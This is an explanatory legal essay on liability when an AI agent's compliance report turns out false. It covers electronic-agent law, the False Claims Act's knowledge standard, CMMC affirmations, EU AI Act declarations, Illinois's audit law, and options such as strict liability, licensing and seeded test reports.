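In the United States, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, its drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. In one of their examples, a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low. The order and the company name at the bottom of it are both the company's acts, just as if an employee had typed them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* provides that two programs can also make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule on electronic agents,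 provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the party it binds (U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2004)).

The drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Nothing in the Act suggests that the user's responsibility shrinks as the program becomes more capable.

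A company could still dispute a signature, because under the Act a mark is a signature only if someone means it as one. Suppose a company gives its agent a private key to open a database, and the agent uses the key to sign a compliance certificate for a customer. The company could argue that it never intended to sign anything. That argument would be much weaker if the company had set up the agent to issue certificates. A cautious customer can ask for a written list of the documents the agent may sign.

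A company can also be liable outside a contract for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that passengers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

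Moffatt won by showing that relying on the answer was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A business that relies on a machine-generated compliance report might find reasonable reliance harder to show, since it often has its own experts and a contract that limits what it may rely on. The decision does not bind other courts, but the tribunal applied the ordinary test for careless statements and needed no special law on AI.

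Some statements require a human signer. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the US Code, federal courts accept a written declaration in place of an affidavit if the person making it signs and dates it "under penalty of perjury". Perjury means wilfully stating as true something one does not believe, and nobody can prosecute a program for that. An AI agent can draft a declaration about the nightly check on two-factor login, but an employee has to sign it. If the employee has only read the agent's report, they can honestly declare only that the agent produced it, not that every account was protected.

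European Union law offers another way to attribute a document to a company when no employee has signed it. Software can apply the company's electronic seal automatically. If the seal is qualified, the law presumes that the document came from the company and has not been altered, so the company would find it hard to disown a report on the ground that an AI agent had sealed it. But a seal cannot replace a signature where the law requires a named individual to sign.

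### What "knowingly" means

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor that invoices the government while falsely stating that it meets security rules may be breaking the Act if those rules mattered to the government's decision to pay.

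The U.S. Code (2010) defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true, and requires no proof of intent to defraud the government. The leading interpretation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistleblowers alleged that two pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices as "usual and customary" although they sold many drugs at a discount. A lower court held that the chains could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person could have read the phrase as they did. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because whether a defendant acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depends on what it actually believed when it made the claim.

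On this reading, a person is deliberately ignorant if they know there is a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking. A person is reckless if they are "conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and make the claim anyway. An officer who privately doubts that two passwords count as two factors therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the rule is vague, though one who honestly misread the rule has a defence.

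In a footnote, the Court left open whether a person can also be reckless about a risk so obvious that they should have known of it. Several appeals courts had already accepted a similar standard, as Gillespie (2025) explains in the *Wake Forest Law Review*. In *United States v. Krizek* (1997), the government accused a psychiatrist of submitting 8,002 false or unlawful bills. Other people had prepared the bills in his name, and he had not reviewed them. The appeals court upheld a finding that he was reckless and said the government did not have to prove his subjective intent. Gillespie wants courts to keep an objective test so that doctors cannot use AI billing software to avoid liability.

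*Krizek* is probably the nearest precedent for an officer who signs whatever an AI agent produces. It is unclear how much of its reasoning remains valid after *SuperValu*, but the practical difference may be small, because a jury can infer that the officer noticed a risk if it was obvious.

### False scores and the official who affirms

A recent settlement shows how the False Claims Act applies to compliance statements. Two Navy contracts required LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics firm, to implement 110 security controls. In October 2021 it reported a perfect score of 110, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors later gave it −170, on a scale that runs down to −203 because a firm loses up to five points for a missing control. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense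 Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims were only allegations, with no finding of liability.

That sum was twice the restitution, which equaled about 37% of the roughly $682,000 LOGZONE had received. The government thus did not treat the firm's work as worthless. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, a similar 2.1 times the restitution in the Justice Department's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026). The former employee who brought the case was to receive $375,823, according to GRC Report.

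A contractor's owners and buyers can also end up paying. A private equity firm joined its aircraft-engine company in a $1.75 million settlement (Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). Nightwing joined an $8.4 million settlement over conduct at a Raytheon business that allegedly ended years before Nightwing acquired it (Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*). According to ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working*, the government now concentrates on the gap between what contractors certify and what they do, rather than on breaches. A false score can therefore be expensive even without a breach, whether a person or a program calculated it.

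The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 because contractors had long scored themselves, and it began applying the program in November 2025. DefenseScoop reports that the next phase, scheduled for November 2026, requires vendors that handle sensitive information to prove compliance through a certified outside assessor. A senior official of the contractor must also affirm that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them.

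An assessor's certificate lasts up to three years, but the official must repeat the affirmation every year. Between assessments, the official has no new outside result to rely on, and that is when a company would be most tempted to use an AI agent's report instead.

### When trusting an agent becomes reckless

No court appears to have decided when reliance on an AI agent's compliance report is reckless. The definitions in *SuperValu* suggest how a court might classify some typical cases.

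| What the officer knew or did before signing | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| The agent had done well in blind tests on similar systems, then made an unexpected error | Honest mistake |
| Nobody had tested the agent, but nothing had visibly gone wrong | Careless, or reckless if the officer realised the danger |
| The officer saw a warning that the agent could not read 40 accounts | Reckless |
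| The officer stopped staff from testing the agent, to avoid learning of problems | Deliberately ignorant |
| The officer knew that 40 accounts lacked two-factor login | Actual knowledge |

The difficult case is when no one tested the agent. An officer who never considered whether the agent might be wrong was not conscious of any risk. By late 2026, though, few compliance officers could credibly say they had never considered that an AI makes mistakes, particularly if the vendor's terms told them to check its output. Whether the risk was justifiable depends partly on how easily it could have been reduced. If an employee could have tested the agent in an afternoon on accounts whose settings the company already knew, signing without the test is hard to justify.

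Testing doesn't remove the problem entirely. If an officer signs 40 reports a year from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the officer should expect two of them to be false, without knowing which two. The chance that at least one is false is 87% if the errors are independent. *SuperValu* does not give a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. The company can protect itself by changing what it states. "Our agent found no unprotected accounts, and in tests it missed 5% of them" may be true even when "every account is protected" is false, though a regulator that requires full compliance may refuse to accept it.

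Lawyers disagree about whether AI will make knowledge easier or harder to prove. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers will find it harder. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) notes that AI billing systems commonly record confidence scores, exceptions and overrides, which may show that a user suppressed a warning to get bills out faster. Whistleblowers are typically insiders who can see those records. Compliance agents can keep the same kinds of records, so knowledge will probably be easier to prove against a company that keeps them. A company that kept fewer would have little evidence that it had supervised the agent.

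### The provider's declaration under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must accept responsibility in writing before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. For biometric systems, the provider may do this only if it has applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

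The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The Act requires the declaration to be machine-readable, so an AI agent could produce nearly all of it. But it must state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, and it must carry a signature with the signer's name and function. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements, even if a notified body has approved the system.

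This responsibility does not depend on knowledge. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies have a lower ceiling). Authorities consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount. These fines apply to the provider, not the employee who signed, so an honest employee risks much less than an American officer who signs under penalty of law.

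These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

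The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer other than its fee, and the fee must not depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these systems and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

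These are useful protections, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Public authorities may also see less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the audit provisions as covering access, reporting, retention and publication, and does not mention the auditor's own use of AI. An auditor who had an AI agent read the developer's files would presumably have to meet the same standards of competence and independence. The law makes automated checking easier by requiring developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, to help others verify claims about their models (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois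 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor who used the developer's own model might satisfy the rule on financial interests but still miss whatever that model tends to miss.

### One false attestation and five parties

Suppose a company makes parts for the Navy and pays a supplier to run the computers that hold the designs. The Defense Department, as both customer and regulator, requires two-factor login on those computers. The company's AI agent reads the supplier's records and certifies that every account uses it. An independent assessor accepts the certification without testing any logins. A senior officer of the company signs the affirmation, and the department relies on it and pays 12 monthly invoices. In fact, 40 accounts belonging to the supplier's temporary staff need only a password.

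| Party | Duty | State of mind required | Likely defence | Usual contract limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Meet the security terms and supply accurate records | None for breach of contract; at least recklessness for causing a false claim | Nobody asked about temporary staff | A cap, often tied to annual fees |
| Company | Meet the department's rules and submit true claims | None for breach of contract; at least recklessness under the False Claims Act | It tested the agent and believed the report | It may recover money from others but cannot hand over its duty |
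| Officer | Affirm truthfully | At least recklessness under the Act; knowledge and wilfulness for a criminal false statement | Honest reliance on the agent and the assessor | The company may cover the officer's costs, but usually not for deliberate wrongdoing |
| Maker of the agent | Supply software that works as described | None for breach of warranty; at least recklessness for causing a false claim | Its terms told the company to check the output | A cap on damages and a disclaimer of accuracy |
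| Independent assessor | Test competently and report honestly | Carelessness towards its client; at least recklessness under the Act | A sample cannot find everything | A cap, and limits on who may rely on the report |

The company has the most to lose. It promised two-factor login and did not deliver it, so the department can pursue contract remedies no matter what anyone believed. If the company was also reckless, it could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each of the 12 invoices. McGuireWoods warns that the government will hold companies responsible regardless of their agreements with vendors.

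Those agreements may also leave the company with most of the cost. If the agent costs $60,000 a year, the maker's liability is capped at a year's fees, and the company settles for $2 million, it can recover at most 3% of that from the maker. The supplier's cap may be higher, and caps often do not apply to fraud. If the supplier deliberately left the temporary staff off its list, the company would have a much better claim against it, and so might the government.

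The maker of an AI agent may be liable even if it has no contract with the government. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) argues that a developer could be liable for causing false claims if it knew that government requirements applied to its product. A maker can also face penalties for its marketing. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a $1 million order against a firm that had misleadingly advertised an AI tool as able to make websites comply with accessibility guidelines. But that case concerned advertising, and a maker that described its error rate honestly would be much harder to hold liable for a single false report.

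The first claim against the assessor would probably come from its client. Outsiders who relied on a careless report have often had trouble suing, especially in New York since *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). In that case, a lender relied on accountants' approval of an insolvent company's books. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim but allowed a fraud claim, because a jury could find that the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified. An assessor who accepted the agent's conclusion without testing a single login would be open to the same accusation.

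If the company had sent the false attestation to New York's financial regulator instead, it would not have claimed any federal money, so the False Claims Act would not apply. The regulator could still penalise the company for breaking the rule on two-factor login, as it did with Healthplex.

### Whether responsibility disappears

In this case, the company has to fix the accounts and answer for the breach, just as it would if an employee had made the mistake. For these basic duties, there is no "responsibility gap", a term philosophers and lawyers sometimes use when a machine causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

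An officer who believed a well-tested agent and an independent assessor should not be punished for a false attestation under the False Claims Act or the criminal law on false statements. Sarbanes-Oxley certificates leave room for the same defence. This is often the right result, because imprisoning an officer for an error that nobody could reasonably have found would not make later reports more accurate.

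More troubling, the agent may record a problem in a log that nobody reads. Suppose the log contains the line "40 accounts excluded: no access", but the agent's summary does not. If an employee had discovered those accounts on the job, the law would normally treat the company as knowing about them. Under American agency law, however, a program is its user's instrument rather than a legal agent, so an unread log entry may not count as the company's knowledge. The law could therefore treat a company that replaced its compliance staff with software as knowing less than before, even though the company held more information.

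Courts could close much of this gap without new legislation. A company that sets up an agent to find unprotected accounts and never reads the exceptions it reports is avoiding information it asked for, which may amount to deliberate ignorance or recklessness. It would be harder to hold a company liable if each employee knew only part of the truth. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government prove knowledge under the False Claims Act by combining what different employees knew.

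### Comparing the remedies

Strict liability would make the company pay for a false attestation even if it didn't know the attestation was false. Its main advantage is that it rewards testing. When liability depends on knowledge, companies have a reason not to test their agents, because testing may reveal errors that make them liable, and without it they can plead honest belief. But if the sums are large, strict liability may lead careful companies to hedge every statement or stop making them.

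An EU directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026 imposes strict liability on makers of defective software. It covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, so it would not compensate the Navy or the company in the example.

Mandatory human review would put a person between the agent and the regulator, which helps if the reviewer has independent evidence, such as the result of trying to log in. A reviewer who sees only the agent's report will probably approve it, because a false report can look exactly like a true one. Review can also cost more than the agent saves, and reviewing every report would leave less time for the doubtful ones.

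Licensing gives assessors something to lose and would stop some incompetent firms, but a licence shows that the holder once met certain conditions, not that its latest report is right. Accountants already need a licence to sign SOC 2 reports, and that did not prevent the dispute over Delve. Licensing would do more if the regulator also sent each assessor, and any AI agent it used, a few disguised test systems with known faults. The regulator could then decide who kept a licence based on how many of the faults each assessor caught.

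Insurance would spread the cost, and an insurer might demand test results before setting a price. But a false attestation can void the coverage, as happened to the electronics manufacturer ICS after Travelers challenged its application. A policy also pays only the people it covers, and insurers generally refuse to pay for a customer's own fraud.

The most promising combination is moderate strict liability for the company and heavier penalties for anyone who acted knowingly or recklessly. Strict liability would give the company a reason to test its agent even if no officer faced prison, and the heavier penalties would give officers a reason not to ignore the results. Licensing and insurance could support this, but neither would identify the unprotected accounts.

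### Keeping the signature from becoming a formality

All of these arrangements still involve a person's signature, but a signature can mean little when one employee signs 10,000 documents a month, as happened at mortgage servicers. An AI agent could cause the same problem by producing reports faster than anyone can check them. A company might also choose a junior employee to sign because that person knows too little to be guilty of wrongdoing. CMMC partly guards against this by requiring a senior official to sign.

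Even an empty signature identifies someone to question, but regulators could make it more useful by changing what the signer certifies. An officer who signs "every account is protected" is repeating the agent's conclusion. The officer could instead certify that two named employees tried to log in to 100 randomly chosen accounts on March 3 with only a password, that none of the attempts succeeded, and that the agent could not read 40 other accounts. Both the officer and an investigator can check each of these statements, and the officer could not blame the AI if nobody had made the attempts.

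Companies can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A company could mix 20 false reports into those an officer reviews each year and record how many the officer rejects. An officer who caught 18 could use that result as evidence to defend the signature. One who caught only two would have good reason to stop signing until the company changed the review. If the company knew the result and kept using the same signer, it would find it hard to plead an honest mistake.
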